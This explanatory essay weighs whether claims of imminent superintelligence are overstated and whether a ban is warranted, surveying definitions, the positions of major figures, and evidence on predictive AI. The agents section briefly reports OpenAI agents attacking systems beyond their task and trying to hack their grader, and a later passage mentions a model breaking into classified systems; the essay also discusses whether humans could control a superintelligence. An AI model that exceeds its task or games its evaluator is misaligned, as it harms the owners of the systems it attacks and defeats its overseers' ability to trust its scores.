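# Whether claims of imminent superintelligence are overstated, and whether a ban on it is warranted

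## The dispute and its basic terms

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though writers set the threshold differently. It would go well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. For most of its history, the idea was mainly a subject for philosophers, futurists and novelists. In the 2020s, the heads of the largest AI companies began to say their firms might build superintelligence within years, and a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators now want to ban it by law. Others think these claims exaggerate what AI can do, how quickly it will change the world, or how dangerous it would be.

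Two events in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the dispute. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's AI, Claude. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, wrote that superintelligence had arrived. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person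 can, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

Musk and LeCun had the same facts. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, which somewhat weakens LeCun's example, but they do so only within chosen areas, and household robots are as clumsy as LeCun says. The two disagree partly about the meaning of a word and partly about what will happen next.

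### Models, training and compute

The systems at issue are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, a computer sets these numbers automatically. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error. Much of the worry about control arises because developers do not choose the individual parameters, and nobody can yet fully explain a model's behaviour from them.

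In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun puts a typical training set at about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. After that, it can answer questions, work through a problem in steps and use tools. People who dismiss these systems as next-word predictors are right about the first stage but leave out the later ones, which have produced much of the recent progress.

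An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. Software around the model passes its output to a tool such as a web browser or command line, then feeds the result back in as new text so the model can pick the next step. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot's mistakes, an agent's can have effects outside the conversation without a person acting on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" responsible for evaluating their performance.

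Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For the first stage of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Regulators and companies often use compute to decide which developers a rule should cover. Anthropic's proposed framework for the most advanced models, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and have large AI revenues or research budgets. A model of about 55 billion parameters trained on LeCun's 30 trillion tokens would roughly reach that threshold. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to train it, so developers rent or build data centres full of specialised chips.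 Anthropic expects dangerous models to require less compute over time, and wants to move eventually to thresholds based on what a model can do.

After training a model, a developer can keep its parameters private and sell access, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall it after release, and a user with modest skill can often remove its safeguards with further training.

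Researchers score and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Benchmarks are useful because they give each system the same questions, but developers can optimize their systems for a particular benchmark. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people who announce AGI based on such scores have confused them with flexibility in the real world.

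### Two questions that come apart

The dispute involves a factual question, whether superintelligence is near or people who say so exaggerate, and a practical one, whether the law should prohibit its development. The answers need not go together, though some people who expect superintelligence soon do want a ban, and some sceptics see no need for one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, signed a 2025 call for a prohibition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes his warning that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". LeCun answers no to both questions, rejecting the forecast and the alarm. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun also considers Amodei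 "deluded".

Amodei is one exception to this pattern. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 he expected what he calls "Powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a data center", within one to two years, which is not far from superintelligence. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely.

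Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the three who called the rumours of AGI exaggerated, still supports some restrictions on AI development. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill as too broad, too permanent and too focused on hypothetical risks. But he thinks the United States may need a temporary pause, possibly for several years, and recommends replacing the bill's wording with a conditional prohibition, under which developers could build more general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating to an independent authority that they can control them. The replacement wording comes from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the call that Bengio signed.

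Whether to ban superintelligence depends on more than a forecast of when it will arrive. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 5% may still want a ban if the harm would be irreversible and a ban would have few drawbacks, while someone who puts it at 90% may think that no government could enforce one.

### The main positions

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence include the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014; ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has worked on the control of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The Future of Life Institute organised the 22 October 2025 call for a ban until scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public supports it (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence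 Ban*, 2025). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, backed the text, though thezvi notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares would have written a different one.

Amodei wants to pace AI, which means slowing its most advanced development through rules and agreements without prohibiting it. Under his definition, training and technical progress continue, but developers have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they have done so. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar answered, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

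The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology. They expect it to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits, takes far longer than invention. They also expect people to be able to stay in control of AI. They hold that AI will not have sudden effects when it crosses some threshold of capability, and that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

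LeCun and Marcus doubt that language models can reach human-like intelligence. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun said that they are not a viable path to it. His company, AMI Labs, works instead on "world models", which build an internal representation of their surroundings and use it to anticipate what will happen. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Marcus gives language models that label and says he thinks AGI could bring the revolution that they have not. Neither says that machines can never match people. LeCun has a commercial stake in world models, just as Amodei has one in language models.

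Another group opposes limits because it sees a race with China. According to Business Today (2026), President Trump has said that a slowdown would only benefit global competitors, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that a slowdown will not happen. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes a different argument in the same source, that companies that find their unreleased models dangerous should slow down on their own, without government involvement. Trump went further at the United Nations in September 2026, saying "We will only encourage superintelligence". But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also announced in that speech that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in US government documents, so he may have been promising to encourage AI in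 general.

Some critics fit none of these groups. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software.

### The argument for a ban

The case for prohibition usually reaches the public as a single warning. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, and that humanity might lose control, as Common Dreams reported. Wang did not go on to ask for a ban. Getting from such a warning to a ban takes five premises:

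1. Current methods have no ceiling short of superintelligence. With more compute, more data and better training, language models and the agents that run on them will go on improving until they greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
2. Ability on tests carries over to the world. A system that beats experts on benchmarks can also do the experts' work, in real conditions and without constant help.
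3. AI will speed up its own development. AI systems will build better AI systems with less and less human contribution, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
4. Humans could not control the result. Developers would be unable to make a superintelligence pursue the aims they intend, or to stop it if it did not.
5. A ban would reduce the danger at acceptable cost.

The forecast that superintelligence is near depends on claims about methods, tests and self-improvement, but not equally on each. If AI turns out to be poor at AI research, human researchers might still reach superintelligence, only later. If language models stop improving before they reach superintelligence, another method might still succeed, and LeCun is trying to develop one. A gap between test results and real-world ability would weaken the forecast more, because test results make up so much of the evidence for rapid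 progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast's second and third premises. In August 2026 they argued from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Amodei holds that the acceleration has begun. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September he was attributing a drastic speed-up since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The two claims are compatible, because AI can write most of a laboratory's code while people still decide what is worth trying.

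Some bans don't depend on the premise that humans could never control a superintelligence. A permanent prohibition makes most sense if that premise is true, but a prohibition that ends when scientists agree on safety needs only the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to control one. The weaker claim would be much harder to refute, because that would require showing that somebody does know how. Amodei rejects the stronger claim, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

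The last premise combines a claim about whether a ban would be effective with a claim about what it would sacrifice. A ban that bound only American companies might change who builds superintelligence without reducing the danger, which is the worry behind the appeals to China. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A ban would sacrifice less of that benefit if narrower systems, which the Future of Life Institute would leave legal, could do the same work.

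## What counts as superintelligence

Everyone who uses the word superintelligence means something beyond human-level ability, but they disagree about how far beyond, and some add conditions that have little to do with ability. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), gave the definition that most later ones resemble. A context note to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 call for a ban, gives its organisers' definition. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, uses a more demanding definition than either in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

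The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tracks two narrower milestones instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies them in a November 2026 post as the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

| Definition | What the AI must do | Whom it must beat | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Be much smarter in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skills | The best human brains | Must be an intellect, not an organisation |
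| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly outperform on essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | None |
| Miotti | Be vastly more capable | Humans | Full autonomy, and the power to overpower states' security institutions |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Take over AI research | AI researchers | None |
| TED-AI | Automate all white-collar work | Top experts | None |

Bostrom's definition and the Statement's would cover much the same machines. Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and neither definition requires it to have aims of its own, so a machine that only answered questions could qualify under both.

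Miotti's definition of superintelligence covers only agents that pursue their own objectives with no human control over what they do. It would exclude an AI that outperformed everyone at everything but stayed under its developer's control. The definition makes the danger much easier to establish, because an AI that nobody controls and that can overpower a state is dangerous almost by definition. The premise that humans could not control a superintelligence therefore needs little further argument. But more argument is needed to show that somebody will build one, because making an AI that capable would not be enough if its developer could control it.

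A Superhuman AI Researcher might be very bad at law or diplomacy, but it matters because it could build better AI systems, which Mowshowitz expects would quickly lead to TED-AI. TED-AI comes close to the Statement's definition, though it covers only the cognitive tasks in paid office work. Mowshowitz treats both milestones as forms of superintelligence, and says people typically use the word for AIs that can do approximately everything better than "you". For most readers, that is a much lower standard than outperforming all humans.

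### AGI and transformative AI

AGI means roughly human-level intelligence, but nobody has settled how to tell when a machine has reached it. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A later proposed test was whether a machine could make coffee in a stranger's home. The writer Jasmine Sun has collected more than 20 definitions of AGI and asks in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* whether people will know it when they see it.

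In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor sort these definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- Some depend on the system's impact. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can test this in a laboratory, because it depends on what society lets AI do. An AI cannot replace a medical researcher if no one will let it experiment on people.
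- Others depend on how the system works inside, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this directly, and systems keep passing the tests meant to stand in for it.
- The most common depend on behaviour in controlled settings, usually scores on benchmarks, which developers can raise without making a system much use.

People can therefore give opposite answers about the same system. In response to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader of the philosophy blog said that LLMs had reached that level more than two years earlier, another wrote "of course not", and a third thought the idea of human intelligence too incoherent to define.

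Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however capable it is. A large number of modest systems might together be transformative, and a superintelligence might change nothing if it never left its developer's data centre. Transformative AI can also be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, since they count electricity as a normal technology. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for their view, but would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

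### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the forecasts of superintelligence and the concept itself, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Nobody has a definition of intelligence that works well across species, let alone the single scale people often picture, running from simple animals through humans to superintelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had already concluded on similar grounds that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

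They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. A person today has much the same brain as a person 10,000 years ago, but can cross an ocean in an afternoon. On this view AI is another tool, and it is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it.

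Capability is an AI system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power depends on the surroundings in which people place the system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes the two. It includes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, and powers, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which an AI has only if someone grants them. However capable AI becomes, people can choose to keep it under supervision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they also argue that the distinction rebuts the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous.

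For the same reason, they deny that AGI is a milestone. The atomic bomb was one, because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed world politics at once. In their view, no level of AI ability is significant in that way, so nobody could observe the moment an AI reached it, and the economic effects would still take decades to appear as the technology spread. If a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently. Narayanan and Kapoor still listed the essay among their foundational ones in August 2026. They doubt that recursive self-improvement will produce an explosion in ability, but they admit that they could be wrong, that some sudden effects might follow, and that early warning systems are therefore important. Definitions of AGI would not provide the warning, since an AI could meet one while being far from improving itself, or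 be close to improving itself without meeting one.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, begins its reply to the objection that intelligence has no single scale by citing a joke paper. The 2017 paper, by Garfinkel and colleagues, used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, and a hot air balloon might have negative weight, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about both.

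I think this disposes of the charge of meaninglessness.

The Statement's wording does not need a scale, because an AI that beat every human at every task would be superior however the tasks were weighted. Comparing AI with people who use AI sets a standard that no AI could meet. For example, someone who copies a chess engine's moves plays as well as the engine, so by that standard the engine is no better at chess than its user, even though the engine chooses every move.

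The argument about power is harder to dismiss, but it separates tools from intelligence too sharply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that humans can transform the world because they combine their cognitive abilities with the culture and technology they inherit and create. Inventing tools takes intelligence, and so does using them, since a chimpanzee with a laboratory would discover very little. Some capabilities also help a system acquire power. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A system that can break in does not need anyone to grant it access. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that people design the defences too, but control then depends on how good those defences are.

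### Four hard cases

A chess engine can beat any human but meets none of the definitions in the table, because it can only play chess. A language model that can use a chess engine is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil that language models are mediocre chess players at best, but that a model with tools can download an engine and win. They accept that such a system would be superhuman at chess, because if humans get credit for what they do with tools, AI should too.

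Chess may also give a misleading idea of how far AI can surpass human performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan attributes human limits in chess to computation and in medical research to missing knowledge, and suggests that in writing the limits are intrinsic to the task. He argues that most tasks are not like chess, and he and Kapoor predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may be close to its limit, but sees no reason why the limit should fall exactly where humans are now. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts, and better ways of combining forecasts then outperformed individuals. If many tasks do have a low ceiling, an AI could be as good as possible at them without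 greatly outperforming anyone. A sensible definition of superintelligence therefore has to leave out such tasks, which include noughts and crosses, where no machine can greatly outperform a careful adult.

A program can be superhuman at one task, as fuzzers are at finding software flaws, without being a superintelligence under any definition here. Programmers have long used fuzzers to feed enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs into a program and record what makes it crash. Fuzzers find flaws that no person would have the patience to look for, but they typically stop at the crash, and a person has to work out whether an attacker could use it. A model that can find a flaw and then use it to break in is much closer to Miotti's autonomous agent, though fuzzers and the model are both better than people at finding flaws.

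The leading AI systems of late 2026 are hard to classify. Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, yet by Anthropic's own figures Claude Fable 5.2 fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticises the usual ladder from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. A system this uneven has no obvious place on that ladder. However good its best work is, it falls short of "practically every field" and "essentially all cognitive tasks". It could still be harmful or important. Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects long before it matches humans in every respect.

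Finally, suppose a company ran thousands of copies of an AI that was only as able as a skilled human but worked many times faster. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes ordinary companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with them. But anyone could talk to one of the copies, and the definition allows a superintelligence to be a network of computers. Bostrom's 2014 book is broader. *Superintelligence 5* summarises its three kinds: speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster; collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects; and quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The company's copies would have speed and numbers but not quality. For some tasks, speed helps more than numbers. A person working ten times faster would find a fact online in a tenth of the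 time, while ten people searching in parallel might be only a little quicker than one.

Under the Statement's definition, the answer depends on whether doing a year's work in a week counts as outperforming someone. The copies could meet the TED-AI milestone if each matched the best person in its field, but probably not if each matched an average professional. In Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences, which would make the word of little use to anyone drafting a ban. The AI Futures Project thinks the company of copies would be alarming enough whatever it was called. Even if nothing can be smarter than the brightest humans, people would face minds just as smart that run much faster and that developers can mass-produce.

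### What today's systems meet

The public AI systems of December 2026 clearly do not meet Bostrom's definition, the Statement's definition or the TED-AI milestone, because they still get too much ordinary work wrong. They do not meet Miotti's definition either. Mythos's break-ins are some progress towards its last condition, but breaking into a government's computers is far short of overpowering its security forces.

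Current AI systems partly meet the standard for a Superhuman AI Researcher. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people still have better ideas and "research taste", according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Whether these systems count as AGI depends on the definition. They would probably meet the one used by the forecasting site Metaculus in its question on human-machine parity, which is based on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They do not yet meet OpenAI's 2018 definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Nor have they changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

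Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived is therefore false under every definition in the table, though it would be easier to defend if he meant only mathematics. LeCun's counterexamples of driving and housework may count against an AI that is supposed to excel in practically every field, but they don't count against TED-AI, which could automate every office job without being able to load a dishwasher.

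The same confusion affects forecasts. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but he would call a system superintelligent even if it could only take over AI research. A sceptic using Bostrom's definition might call that forecast wildly overstated. If AI were doing all the research at the leading laboratories by the end of 2027 but still failing at ordinary freelance jobs, both could fairly claim to have been right.

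## Predictive AI and generative AI

The word "AI" causes as much confusion as "superintelligence" does. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world with no words for cars, bicycles or spacecraft, only the word "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. The book separates predictive AI from generative AI to avoid the same confusion. People use predictive AI to predict an outcome for a person or event, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient will become ill, usually to guide a decision. Generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents, produces text, code, images or actions.

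Narayanan told VentureBeat that when he first spoke about AI snake oil, he was talking almost entirely about predictive AI. According to MIT Sloan, he and Kapoor hold that some tools now used in hiring, lending and criminal justice don't work. A reader who hears that AI cannot predict who will repay a loan may reasonably wonder how it could soon outperform all humans at nearly everything. Whether the failures of predictive AI are a good reason to doubt imminent superintelligence depends on why they occur.

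AI is called predictive or generative according to what people use it for. The labels are a poor guide to how a system works, since a language model also writes by predicting one token at a time. A manager could use the same model as generative AI to draft a job advertisement and as predictive AI to judge which applicant will stay longest.

Some well-known systems fit neither class well, and Narayanan speaks of "other types of AI". AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists call this prediction, but the shape is a physical fact that a laboratory could measure today, not a future event. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, predicts its chance of winning from each position and then acts on that prediction by choosing a move. Both systems were very successful, so the case against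 predictive AI must be about predicting what will happen to particular people, not about prediction in general.

### How well predictive AI works

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, an unusually thorough test of whether machine learning can predict the course of a life. Social scientists had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing their parents and teachers and visiting their homes. The organisers gave 160 teams the records of 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household had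 been evicted or had suffered material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organisers scored each set of predictions against the simplest possible guess, the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic statistical model with four variables did almost as well, and beat many of the teams. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

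The teams used widely varying methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they all made large errors on the same few families. This makes it hard to blame the teams, and a better algorithm would probably not have helped much. Either the records left out important factors, or those factors had not arisen yet. Salganik and colleagues, who include Narayanan, caution that they measured six outcomes in one study and that other data might allow better predictions. For instance, the records left out genetic and geographic information, and a few thousand families is a small sample for modern machine learning.

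COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They took 1,000 defendants from a Florida county and recruited 400 people online, each of whom read 50 short descriptions and guessed whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The average participant was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so guessing "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time. A simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, nearly matched COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137. The company behind COMPAS,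 equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those 137 items record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. That makes the contrast with two inputs less striking but doesn't change COMPAS's accuracy.

Later results were more favourable to the algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms did better than people in three other sets of cases in which reoffending was rarer. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. Without this feedback, participants predicting violent crime were right only 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS. But only 11% of the defendants committed a violent offence, so predicting that nobody would do so is also right 89% of the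 time. Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison using data from a south-western state, giving people and algorithms fuller information and asking them to rank offenders by risk. The half that people ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for the state's existing tool and 80% for a model that Lin and colleagues built.

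Bansak (2018) reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that the crowd was also overconfident. When nearly everyone agreed that a defendant would reoffend, the true rate was well below what their agreement implied, while statistical models gave probabilities much closer to the real rates. Courts need accurate probabilities because a risk high enough to justify supervision may be too low to justify jail. "Doesn't work" is therefore too strong a description of scores like COMPAS, which predict poorly but can still be better than the human judgement they would replace.

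### One alert in eight

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, one of the largest American suppliers of hospital software, sold a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

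| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model caught 33% of those cases, a figure known as its sensitivity, and correctly stayed silent in 83% of the others, its specificity. An 83% success rate with healthy patients sounds respectable, but there were 14 times as many patients without sepsis as with it, so their false alarms swamped the true ones:

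share of alerts that are right = (0.07 × 0.33) / (0.07 × 0.33 + 0.93 × 0.17) ≈ 0.13

The exact counts in the table give 12%, or about one alert in eight. Doctors had already noticed many of the patients whom the alerts correctly flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic had advertised a much better model. A common measure of such tools is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A coin toss would give 0.5. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. One of the Michigan researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis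 wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which doctors would not do. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, and pointed to a South Carolina study that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed even more.

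Epic has since replaced the model with a better one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Each hospital had tuned the new version on its own records. Yet at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. At the hospital with the best AUC, one alert in five was correct, because under 2% of its patients developed sepsis. Even a good predictor of a rare event will mostly raise false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, and is small if a nurse checks a patient but large if a court jails a defendant.

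The improvement also suggests that the first model failed partly because of its design. For example, its inputs included antibiotic orders, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Wang and colleagues cite the sepsis model as evidence that social outcomes are hard to predict, but sepsis is a biological event, and they contrast social outcomes with more predictable biological ones. The Fragile Families result is much better evidence for their claim.

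### When a good prediction makes a bad decision

Wang and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, object more broadly to "predictive optimization", in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and makes decisions about them on that basis. Their objection would apply even if the model were accurate. A university would be using predictive optimization if it admitted the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it trained a model to copy its admissions officers. They drew 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, then studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child abuse. They looked for seven flaws in each and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every case.

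One flaw of predictive AI is that knowing what is likely to happen isn't enough to decide what to do. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city, but only the first would benefit from extra tutoring. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a judge sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the bail itself can make reoffending more likely. Developers also often predict something because it is easy to measure. Optum, a health company, wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their medical costs instead, which are lower for people who have trouble getting care. Past treatment can distort predictions too. One algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, but this was because doctors had sent them to intensive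 care.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. They chose their eight cases for importance, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often predictive AI fails overall. But the objection about decisions does not depend on the failure rate. It would hold even for a model with an AUC of 0.99, so we can infer little from it about how capable AI can become.

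### Why these failures do not show that generative AI will stall

Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw conclusions about one kind of AI from the other. They describe the *AI Snake Oil* project as an effort to call out harmful applications already in use, and their work on AI as normal technology as more forward-looking. Their case for slow change rests mainly on diffusion. The failures of predictive AI are weak evidence about what generative AI can learn to do, although the sepsis model is a reason to treat companies' claims with some suspicion.

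The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge lacked information. Nothing in a nine-year-old's records could reveal that a parent would lose a job five years later because a factory closed. When a mathematician tries to prove a theorem, the axioms and the statement already settle whether a proof exists, and the difficulty is finding it. More computation and better reasoning help with that kind of search, as they helped Claude with the Riemann hypothesis, but they would have done very little for the teams.

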